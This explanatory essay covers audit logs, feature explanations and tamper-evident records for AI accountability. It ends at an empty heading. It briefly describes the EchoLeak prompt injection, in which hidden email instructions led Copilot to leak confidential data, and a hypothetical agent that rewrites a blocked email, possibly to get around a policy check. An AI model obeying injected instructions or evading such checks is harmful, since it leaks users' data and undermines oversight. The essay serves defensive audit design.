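# Audit Logs and Explainability Modules as Accountability Tools for Deployed AI

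## Logs, explanations and accountability: the basic distinctions

Organisations attach audit logs and explainability modules to deployed AI systems so that other people can check what those systems do. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system received, did and returned, kept for later inspection. An explainability module is software that produces an explanation of a system's output, either alongside the output or afterwards. This explanation is a claim about why the system produced that output, and it can be false even when the log is completely accurate.

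### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a statistical model to score loan applications from details such as the applicant's income, existing debts and time at the current address. A higher score means a higher estimated chance of repayment, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below a threshold. A woman applies in March and the lender refuses her.

| Log entry, for the lender's files | Explanation, for the applicant |
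|---|---|
| Time: 3 March, 14:07:31 | Income: -0.4 |
| Model version: 4.2 | Recent address change: -0.3 |
| Inputs: all fields of the application form | |
| Score: 1.0 | |
| Threshold: 1.5 | |
| Output: refuse | |
| Human reviewer: J. Marsh, confirmed 14:52 | |

The left column does not explain why the score was 1.0, and the applicant cannot learn from the right column how far she fell short or that a person called Marsh looked at her case.

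The explanation here is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. In this case, the module attributes a 0.4 drop in the score to her income. The explanation is also post-hoc, since the model's builders did not design the model for people to read, and separate procedures produced the score and the explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) contrasts post-hoc explanations, whose source may have no more information about the decision than an outside observer has, with "introspective" ones, which draw on the system's own decision process. The paper calls it vital to know which kind one has before using it to correct a fault or hold anyone accountable, and it classes most current systems as post-hoc, to varying degrees.

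### Transparency, auditability and accountability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to judge its conduct. Much of the literature on accountability starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" (quoted in Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case, the actor is the lender, and the forum might be a court, a financial regulator or an ombudsman.

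A system can easily have one of these without the others. The lender could keep a perfect log and tell the applicant only that it has declined her. It could also show her the two numbers on a screen and store nothing, but then nobody could reproduce the refusal or check the numbers after the next update to the model. If it published the model's code and a description of the training data but kept no record of individual decisions, it would be transparent, yet an outsider who studied the system would still have no way to check her case. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar earlier finding, that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to demonstrate that a process is fair. Conversely, a lender that opens complete records only to a regulator's auditors has an auditable system that remains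 opaque to the public.

Accountability is harder to separate from the rest. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no AI agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from the paper's definition of accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. Accountability depends less on auditability under Bovens's definition. An ombudsman could order the lender to reconsider because the lender has no records to show, and the lender would then have answered for a system that nobody could audit.

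Conversely, a lender with flawless records is auditable but unaccountable if no outside body can question it or reverse a refusal. Writers disagree about how much such outside power matters to the definition of accountability. Williams and colleagues find "answerability", the need to give an account, at the core of every version of accountability they compare. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats answerability as the part that a record can supply by itself, and reserves "accountability" for cases where the account can lead to correction, remediation or sanction. The stricter sense seems better for a refused applicant, who presumably wants a different decision more than a fuller account of the old one. In that sense, accountability means that an identified party must answer for a system's conduct and that someone can correct or sanction that party.

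### Four questions about one refusal

A dispute over the refusal can turn on any of four questions, and evidence that settles one of them often leaves the others open.

1. What did the system do?
2. Was the output correct?
3. Is the stated reasoning valid? Reasoning is valid when its steps do support the answer, whether or not the model used them.
4. Is the stated reasoning faithful? An explanation is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the output.

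A log entry can be correct in every field even when the lender has wrongly refused an applicant who would have repaid the loan in full. Reading the log will not reveal the error, and the lender is unlikely to discover it another way, because it observes repayment only among the people it lent to.

A correct refusal can have a false log if, for example, the lender has switched to version 4.3 of the model but the logging software still labels each entry "4.2". If the applicant would have defaulted, the refusal was right, but anyone who tries to reconstruct it will examine the wrong model. Brandes, in a preprint on what decision records must preserve, separates the checks that a computer can run on a record's form from the record's truth and from the merits of the decision. A false record passes all the mechanical checks he defines, and finding the falsehood takes evidence from outside the record.

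A correct refusal can also come with a plausible but false reason. Suppose the applicant would have defaulted, and her low income is a good ground for refusing her. The model, however, lowered her score mainly because of the type of phone she used to apply. Phone type and income are correlated among the lender's customers, and the module wrongly attributed the effect to income. The stated reason is valid but unfaithful. Most people who read it would accept it, and the lender would continue to score applicants by phone type.

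Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe this problem as confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These explanations will sound right, but nothing in the method ties them to how the model decided. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it, for instance to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. People cannot catch the fault by inspecting the explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to judge whether the explanation was faithful, they would not need it.

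The opposite combination is a faithful explanation of a bad reason. The model did lower the score because of a recent address change, but the lender's training data recorded a "move" whenever a branch re-entered a customer's file, so the field has no bearing on repayment. An explanation is especially useful in this case because it can lead an engineer straight to the faulty field.

Finally, an output can be wrong even when the reasoning is valid and faithful. Low income and a recent move may both be associated with missed payments in the population, and the model may have used both, but this applicant may still be one of those who pay. A score estimates a probability, so a lender with good reasons for its decisions will still get some of them wrong.

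Usefulness is another property, and it does not guarantee any of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain its decisions. It highlights random content words when its decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because they learn that silly-looking explanations accompany wrong answers. Yet every highlight misrepresents what the model used, so better user performance cannot show that explanations are faithful.

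Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will deviate from that process on some inputs, and they ask for measures of when a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Such measures are still largely lacking. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, researchers can test faithfulness only through indirect proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

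### Where the two tools came from

Logging came to AI from financial accounting and computer security. Verma and colleagues note that people in those fields already saw auditing as a way to promote trust and transparency. Security research also contributed the tamper-evident record, in which a reader can detect later changes even if nothing prevented them. Nian and colleagues use that research as the cryptographic basis for their proposals on agents.

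Explanation methods, by contrast, came from research on models whose workings their own developers could not follow. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, a commentary by Jessica Newman, describes this as the "black box problem", in which developers may know a model's inputs and outputs but often do not know what happens in between. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has made explainable AI a major focus since 2016. Newman reports a 2020 study of 20 organisations, with about 30 interviewees, in which most deployments of explanation methods supported internal engineering work. Staff used explanations as sanity checks and to find spurious correlations, and said it was difficult to give them to end users.

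This history matters for the loan case. An engineer who sees "recent address change: -0.3" can check the number by changing that input and running the model again, but the applicant has no access to the model and has to trust the number.

### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that work on accountability has focused too much on the model. They propose reviewability, in which organisations keep targeted records of the whole decision process, including the human parts, so that a reviewer can assess both a single decision and the process that produced it.

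The approach comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision generally examines the process rather than whether the outcome was right. It asks whether the officials considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, whether they appeared biased, and whether they handed the decision over entirely to someone else. Although the law imposes no general duty to give reasons, courts have reviewed very serious decisions in this way. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the method without claiming that private firms should meet public-sector standards.

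Cobbe and colleagues divide an automated decision into four stages and ask, at each stage, who may have to account to whom and what records that would require. Commissioning covers the system's purpose, impact assessments and procurement. Model building runs from data collection to testing. Decision-making includes deployment, use and the consequences of each decision, and investigation covers audits and disclosures. When the system is used, the relevant records include inputs and outputs, what staff saw on their screens, time stamps, version numbers, unusual events and any human involvement. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure.

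Their main argument is that faults often originate outside the model. In the loan case, somebody chose address changes as an input and may or may not have tested whether the field meant anything. Marsh may have read the file before confirming the refusal, or confirmed it without reading. The right records would settle these questions, but a feature attribution has no bearing on them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and settings were live, who approved them and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, and records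 *about* it, which describe how people commissioned, built and monitored it. The log entry for the refused loan is almost entirely the first kind.

A second argument is that explanations often put the burden of understanding and challenging a model on the person affected. She may have had little choice about being subject to the model, and she probably cares more about the purpose and outcome of the process than about how it works.

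The phone example shows a limit to the argument against explanations. If the model unintentionally marked people down for their phones, that fact would not appear in any procurement file or meeting minutes, so someone would have to probe the model to find it. Cobbe and colleagues include explanation methods among the things that may be worth recording at the point of use, so their disagreement with explanation research is mostly about priority. They also acknowledge that an organisation that records everything can overwhelm its reviewers and create serious privacy risks, and that reviewability "will only go so far" without separate mechanisms of accountability and control. Their paper offers a framework but reports no trial of whether reviewers who have such records reach better judgements.

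### Language-model agents

A lender's scoring model returns one number. A language-model agent is a different sort of system: software runs a language model in a loop, so that the model can call tools, such as a database search or an email program, and act on the results. The log of one run is a transcript, which holds the agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. Nian and colleagues describe a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, after which the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Two lines from the transcript of a similar run might look like this:

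```
09:14:02  reasoning  She wants her March statement. The newest file in the folder is the one to attach.
09:14:05  tool call  send_email(attachment = "statement_0417.pdf"); result: sent
```

Suppose the file belongs to another customer. An auditor can tell from the tool call what the agent did, and the output was plainly wrong. The reasoning is also invalid, because the newest file in a shared folder isn't necessarily hers. But the auditor still doesn't know whether the reasoning is faithful. The model may have picked the file for the stated reason, because it came first in a list, or because of something that appears nowhere in the text.

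Chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, blurs the distinction between log and explanation. In the loan case, separate software produced the log and the explanation, for separate readers, but a transcript puts both in one file. The surrounding software records the tool calls as they happen, while the model itself writes the reasoning, and a reader who sees them side by side may trust them equally. The log is good evidence that the model produced the reasoning at 09:14:02, but no evidence that the reasoning is true.

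A real run may contain hundreds of steps, many of which could have changed the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a provider can log enough to serve the purposes set by European law and still be unable to tell which retrieval, tool call or model step determined a contested decision.

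## What an audit log must contain to answer a question

Designers must choose an audit log's fields before they know what disputes will arise. If a later question depends on a field they left out, recording more entries with the same fields will not answer it.

### The record of a predictive model

The log entry for the refused loan had seven fields, including the time and the model's version number. The time, 14:07:31 on 3 March, lets a reviewer place the refusal before or after other events, such as an update to the model that afternoon. The version number, 4.2, is useful only if it is correct and the lender still has that version. Adding a checksum, a short code computed from the model file, would let a reviewer confirm that a stored file is the one that produced the score.

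The lender needs to store both the application form and the numbers the model received, because other software converts the form before the model runs. "3 yrs" at the current address becomes 36, and an income that the applicant left blank may become the average income of all applicants. A reviewer would need the form to see that the income was left blank and the converted values to see what the software put in its place.

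The threshold needs its own field because the lender can change it without changing the model. The output field should record the decision the applicant received, which may differ from the model's recommendation. The reviewer field names Marsh but does not show whether Marsh had the authority to overturn the refusal.

The entry also lacks a case number, so the lender cannot easily connect the refusal to a later complaint, or an accepted applicant's score to repayment. Ojewale and colleagues build such links into their core schema, the list of fields every record must have. Each event has its own identifier, a time, an actor and an event type, plus identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

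*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each record also include its schema version. If the lender added the reviewer field in January, an empty field in a March record suggests that nobody reviewed the case. A record from the previous December has no such field, so it doesn't show whether anyone did.

### The record of an agent

An agent's record has to cover many more steps, and the model's inputs change at each of them. For the agent that emailed a customer somebody else's statement, a reasonably full record of the decisive step might look like this:

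| Field | Hypothetical entry | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Versions of the model, prompt and tools; sampling settings | Which system acted? |
| Assembled context | The full text the model received before this step | What information did the model have? |
| Retrieved documents | Three files in the shared folder, with their owners | Was the right file available? |
| Tool call | send_email, with the recipient's address and "statement_0417.pdf" | What did the agent try to do? |
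| Result | Sent, 09:14:05 | Did it happen? |
| Permission | May read the folder and email customers | Was the agent allowed to do this? |
| Approval | None | Did a person agree to this email? |
| Retries | Attempt at 09:13:20, blocked: no attachment | Did a check stop an earlier attempt? |
| Delegation | Customer, enquiries agent, email agent | Who asked for this, and through whom? |

The log should include the assembled context, which is easy to overlook. The customer typed one sentence, but the software combined it with standing instructions, retrieved files and the results of earlier steps before calling the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and parsing code, because any of them can introduce the fault. Their case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft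 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Outsiders cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the outputs.

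Permission, approval and delegation need separate fields because an agent can hold a valid credential and still act beyond what anyone asked of it. In the statement case, the agent had permission to read the folder and to email customers, so a check of its credentials would have found nothing wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that each tool call should be traceable to a person and to the limits of what that person delegated. An auditor needs to know whose authority the agent used, for what task, through which other agents and on which service.

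Configuration fields can be wrong even when the rest of the record is accurate. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that logs from its experiments with financial agents recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software had never sent that setting. (Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is.) The paper recommends logging both the settings the experimenter requested and those the software actually sent.

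*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against recording every token (each word or part of a word that a model produces) because this creates thousands of events with no meaningful boundary between decisions. Identifiers that link each step to the ones before it are more useful, since a reviewer can use them to work out what information was available when the agent acted.

### Five dimensions of auditability

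*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) derives the requirements for a log from the verdict an auditor should be able to give. A full verdict covers an action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part corresponds to one dimension with two measures.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
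| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; average share of the necessary fields kept for each logged action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases of the run in the log; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | Share of rules decidable from the log; delay between a violation and the point when the log reveals it |
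| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Strength of protection, from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify it |

The paired measures detect different faults. If an agent makes 20 payments and the log has an entry for each, the share of logged actions is 1. But if reconstructing a payment takes five fields and each entry records only the time, the share of necessary fields is 0.2. If a log covers nine of a run's ten phases, the share of covered phases is 0.9 whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand.

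Lifecycle coverage is the least familiar of the five. In a hypothetical example from Nian and colleagues, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second version. A log that held only the final email would make it look as if nothing had been blocked, and an auditor could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the check. Their measure cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but consider the problem unsolved.

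An organisation has to set its own minimum for each dimension, and the paper offers no evidence on where to set it. The argument for exactly five dimensions is also informal. The authors treat privacy as a constraint on how people collect evidence and acknowledge that future systems may need further dimensions.

### Rules that a log leaves undecidable

Nian and colleagues restrict policy checkability to rules that a computer can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Checking such a rule against a log can show that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log lacks the information to decide.

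Their main formal result concerns the third outcome. A rule is decidable only if the log preserves every field the rule requires for all the steps relevant to it. If one required field is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable, however many entries the log contains.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay suppliers but requires prior approval for each payment. After a year, the log holds 10,000 payments, each with a time, amount, payee, account and result, but it has no field for the approver, and nobody recorded approvals elsewhere. The log would be the same whether a manager had approved every payment or none. An auditor therefore can't determine from these records whether any payment complied with the rule, even with more entries of the same kind.

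Because the log omits the approver, nobody can use it to check whether the person who requested a payment also approved it, whether a director approved the large payments, or whether any manager approved more than 50 in a day. If four of the company's ten rules involve the approver, at most six can be checked from this log.

The company could add fields for the approver's name and the time of approval, which is needed to show whether approval came before payment. Separate approval events would work equally well if each one identified the payment it covered. Either change would help only with future payments, so for past ones the auditor would have to look for evidence outside the log, such as emails from managers.

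Nian and colleagues say that the proposition "is not a deep result", and it follows almost immediately from their definition of a required field. It needs some care with conditional rules. If only payments above £500 need approval, a £20 payment complies whoever approved it, so a log without an approver field is enough to check the smaller payments but not the larger ones. The result is still useful because a company can list its rules before launch and check that the schema has the fields for each. However, a filled approver field can still be false, and the framework does not cover rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

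### A security scan of six projects

Nian and colleagues argue that current systems are hard to audit, and they support this with a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, described in *Agent Audit* (2026), examines Python code and configuration files without running the agent. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted input from the language model without validating it.

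This is evidence that risky code is common in those six projects, but much weaker evidence about their logs, which the scan did not measure. The authors argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, since a system that does not validate tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. That seems too strong, because an agent with an unsafe tool can still log every call to it accurately. Security also does not guarantee auditability, since a secure agent may log nothing.

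The count of 617 findings also calls for caution, because only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. A later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings when run on another assistant, OpenClaw, but then classified 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices.

### Recovering authorship when the log is missing

People often copy text out of the system that produced it without its log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could still work out which of several agents wrote each part.

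Their method must be in place before anything goes wrong. Each agent has a secret key, which the software uses to shift the probabilities slightly before the agent's model chooses each token. This leaves a statistical pattern in the text that readers do not notice. An auditor who holds all the keys later scores every token against each agent's pattern and averages the scores over a sliding window. Where the best-matching agent changes, the auditor marks a boundary, then assigns each segment to the agent whose pattern fits it best.

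In tests with four to six agents arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. A second test used a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, in which the task is to name the agent responsible for the failure. With all agent names removed from the transcripts, the method's accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5%, which is low but well above the baseline methods' 0% to 4.2%.

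The experiments therefore support only the claim that authorship can be recovered after a log is lost if cooperating agents marked their text in advance. The method doesn't work without that preparation, and the authors assume that the agents apply their marks honestly. It recovers the order of segments in the final text, but not tool calls, approvals, or which agents exchanged messages. Authorship also doesn't establish responsibility, because the agent that wrote a false figure may have copied it from another agent.

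### Decisions about the system

Even a complete transcript of a payment agent would not show who decided to let it make payments. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to answer questions like this. It tracks a model through training data collection, base model selection, adaptation, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and incidents.

The trail records human decisions as events in the same way as technical ones. An approval might authorise a dataset or a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or scope, and an attestation formally states something, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each event records who made the decision, why, what it covers and which documents support it. An industry could also add rules to the core schema, such as requiring an approval event before every deployment.

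For the bank's mortgage assistant, such a trail would hold the version and approval records that the investigators need. They would still have to work out why the customer received that advice, because the trail, according to the paper, offers "traceability but not causal explanation".

Nian and colleagues object that this framework covers the life of a model but omits the tool calls, retries and delegations that make up an agent's run. The criticism is fair, but the two records complement each other. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the transcript of the run should show the payment and any approval of it. The lifecycle trail should show who raised the agent's spending limit the week before and whether anybody tested the agent at the new limit. Ojewale and colleagues have written a small proof-of-concept software library but have not tested whether auditors reach better conclusions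 with it.

### Replay

Investigators sometimes want to rerun a decision, which is fairly easy for the loan model. The lender needs the converted inputs, the exact model file, the code around it and the threshold. The score should again be 1.0, and a different score would suggest that part of the record is wrong or missing.

Language models are harder to replay for two reasons. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws, reduces this variation but does not reliably remove it. Many organisations also use models hosted by a provider, which may update them without notice. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats a prompt rerun the next month as a new experiment.

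Khatchadourian measured how much repeated runs vary, using 2,957 runs on two sets of 50 invented cases, one about suspicious transactions and the other about faulty financial data. In the faulty-data cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three of its runs 84% of the time, but it called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In one case, it decided in all three runs to quarantine a record with a negative price, but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, varied its decision on 14% of the suspicious transactions over eight runs, even at temperature zero with a fixed seed.

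Newer models have since replaced these, and the percentages depend on the number of runs. An agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer the other 10% will give the same answer every time in about 73% of sets of three runs, but in only 43% of sets of eight.

One way to avoid this variation is to replay the recorded responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that computes a code from each request to a model or tool and stores the response under that code. During replay, when a request has the same code, the system returns the stored response instead of calling the model or tool again. In strict mode, it compares the new sequence of events with the original and stops at the first difference.

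Such a replay tests the software around the model, but not whether the model would give the same answer again. That may be enough for an audit. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an accepted result can be traced without being reproduced exactly. The organisation has to keep the starting state, the files and outside interactions involved, the check it applied, the resulting state, and the links between them.

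An experiment in *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) suggests that those links matter. A language model audited 44 records from an agent system that develops trading strategies. When the files were linked and ordered by workflow stage, the model found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were in no particular order, it found 43% of the evidence, and none of the decisions could be replayed. The experiment tested one system with an automated auditor, and the replay reused a saved model output.

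A successful replay shows that a process is repeatable, not that it is correct. The loan model will return 1.0 every time, even if the address change that lowered the score was a clerical error. Replaying the email agent's run will attach the wrong customer's statement again. In one of Khatchadourian's most consistent results, a text-only model repeated its decision and its tool record in 100% of cases, but it never called a tool, so the matching tool records were empty lists.

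### The costs of fuller logs

Logging can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report that a system that checks and records each tool call before it runs added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Storage is a larger burden. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy deployment to generate millions of records, and someone has to build tools to search them.

Privacy is the most difficult problem with keeping a full log. To reconstruct what the email agent did, an auditor needs the customer's message, her address and possibly the misdirected statement. A full log therefore collects bank details, private messages and sometimes passwords in one place, where a thief could take them all. An employer could also use the log to monitor staff. Ojewale and colleagues argue that access to logs should itself be logged.

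Deleting logs early reduces these risks but can destroy evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. In the mortgage example, the complaint arrived months after the deployment, so a 30-day log might already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest a short default retention period that the company extends if an investigation begins, and longer retention for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

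Another option is to keep redacted summaries in the main log and store the full text elsewhere under stricter access. Ojewale and colleagues also propose storing hashes, short codes that change if the underlying text changes. But as Khatchadourian notes, a hash can show that a value differs but not what it was. Redaction can also make it impossible to tell from the log whether a rule was followed. If the company removes recipients' addresses from the email agent's log, nobody can use it to check that each statement went to its owner.

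## Whether the log itself can be believed

After the email agent sends a customer someone else's statement, the company that runs the agent has a motive to alter the log. Its engineers can usually edit entries in the database, and an edited entry looks like any other. If the log were tamper-evident, a reader could detect the edit.

### A chain of three entries

The basic tool is the hash, the short code that changes if the underlying text changes. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

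```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)
```

Here e_i is the entry in position i, H is the hash function, and h_(i-1) is the previous entry's hash. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, so h_i depends on every entry up to and including e_i.

Suppose a payment agent's log has three entries. Real hashes are much longer than the four characters used here.

| Entry | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the edit |
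|---|---|---|
| e_1: invoice for £4,000 received | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| e_2: £4,000 paid; approver: none | b204 | e83d |
| e_3: invoice marked as settled | 59af | 16c0 |

A month later, someone changes "none" to "R. Patel" in the payment entry. An auditor who recomputes the chain still gets 7c1e for the invoice, but gets e83d for the payment, where the log has b204. If the culprit also replaced b204 with e83d, the mismatch moves to the settlement entry, because the software computed 59af from b204. Deleting the payment entry would also cause a mismatch there.

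The culprit can also replace 59af with 16c0. The chain is then consistent again, and the auditor will notice the edit only by comparing 16c0 with an old copy of 59af. Changing the final entry is even easier because no later hash depends on it. A chain by itself therefore reveals careless edits, but not a rewrite by someone who controls the entire log.

### Signatures and outside anchoring

Digital signatures make such a rewrite harder. The recording software signs each entry or batch of entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can write to the database without the private key can rebuild the hashes but cannot sign them. The company has the key, however, so it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

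Anchoring addresses this by placing the latest hash outside the company's control. If the company gives 59af to an outsider on the day of the payment, it cannot later produce a different version of the three entries that matches that hash. The outsider does not need to see the entries.

Evidence integrity, one of the five dimensions of auditability that Nian and colleagues propose, has four levels:

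- Level 0: readers have no way to detect changes.
- Level 1: the store is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes bind them together.
- Level 2: hashes link the entries.
- Level 3: the system signs entries or batches, so that a third party can verify them.

The scale has no separate level for anchoring. A company that signs its own log and keeps the key reaches level 3, even though it could rewrite the log and sign it again. When the company is a suspect, an auditor needs to know who holds the key and whether an outsider has a copy of the hashes.

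All of this can be done with little delay. Nian and colleagues' median of 8.3 milliseconds covers the whole check of a tool call, including a network round trip and evaluating the company's rules, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Chaining and signing the records probably accounts for little of that time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event, including hashing, which is less than a hundredth of the 8.3 milliseconds.

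### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that stores eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what actually ran, what changed, which sources the agent had used, which version of the code was running, and who delegated the task. They left out the model's written reasoning, arguing that it varies between models, can contain private or proprietary material, and may be something a provider's contract forbids customers to log. An investigator could use this record to establish that the email agent attached the wrong file, but would not find the agent's remark about taking the newest one.

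The recorder encrypts the full content of each event and stores it separately from the chain, which holds only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys.

After every 100 events, the software builds a Merkle tree. It hashes the events' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an event belongs to the batch, someone needs only seven other hashes from the tree instead of all 100 events. The software then combines the root with the result for the previous batch, so that a missing batch leaves a visible break. It publishes the combined hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

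The blockchain is meant for disputes between organisations. Suppose one firm's agent delegates a task to another firm's agent, and the two firms later disagree about what the first firm authorised. A timestamping service could hold the hashes just as well, but both firms would have to trust the same service before the dispute began. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper for firms that have already agreed on an auditor. They compared the alternatives without testing them against their own system.

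To test detection, they tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second, complete history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event. The bottom row is the most relevant to a dishonest operator, since a company that rebuilds its log from the altered payment onwards has produced this kind of second history, which only anchoring exposed. These rates follow almost directly from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the code works as designed. It does not estimate how often the recorder would catch a determined attacker in practice.

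The full system added about 27 microseconds per event to the median of 20 that plain logging took. Roughly one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. At the paper's assumed fees, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Larger batches cost less but leave more time for tampering. At one event per second, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before a batch of 100 is anchored, and up to about 17 minutes with a batch of 1,000.

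The recorder also made the log easier to search. When the researchers looked for one safety check in an artificial incident, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant event. This improvement doesn't depend on cryptography, so a company could get it with an ordinary database.

### What an intact chain leaves open

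An auditor who verifies a chain against its anchors learns that nobody has changed the entries since they were anchored, but not whether the entries were true when written. The lender whose software labelled every refusal "4.2" after the switch to version 4.3 could chain, sign and anchor those labels, and verification would show only that the false labels had not been changed. Entries written after a break-in can also be false and still pass verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues work within a limit that the security researchers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described in 1999: once an attacker controls the machine, the system can protect only the entries written before that moment.

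The chain also cannot reveal an action that never reached the recorder. If the payment agent pays a supplier through a route the recorder does not cover, the log will have no entry for the payment, and numbering the entries won't reveal a gap because the payment never received a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that completeness is not one of their goals. They suggest that secure hardware could eventually let outsiders check that every action passes through an unmodified recorder, but they have not built this, and they note that it would leave some routes uncovered.

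Finally, verifying a log does not show whether its writer was independent of the system it describes. One company may choose what to record, run the recorder, hold the keys, and then rely on the log in a dispute with a customer whose only evidence may be her own account.

Britain's Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches around 2000. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. About 550 subpostmasters sued. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that software faults had caused discrepancies in branch accounts on many occasions and that the original version of Horizon was far from robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's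 accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

A hash chain would have done little to help the subpostmasters. It would have preserved each false shortfall exactly as Horizon first recorded it, and a transaction that Fujitsu staff inserted through the system would have become a valid entry. The subpostmasters needed access to the fault reports and the records of Fujitsu's interventions, and a forum that did not assume the computer was right.

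### The Hugging Face incident as a test of records

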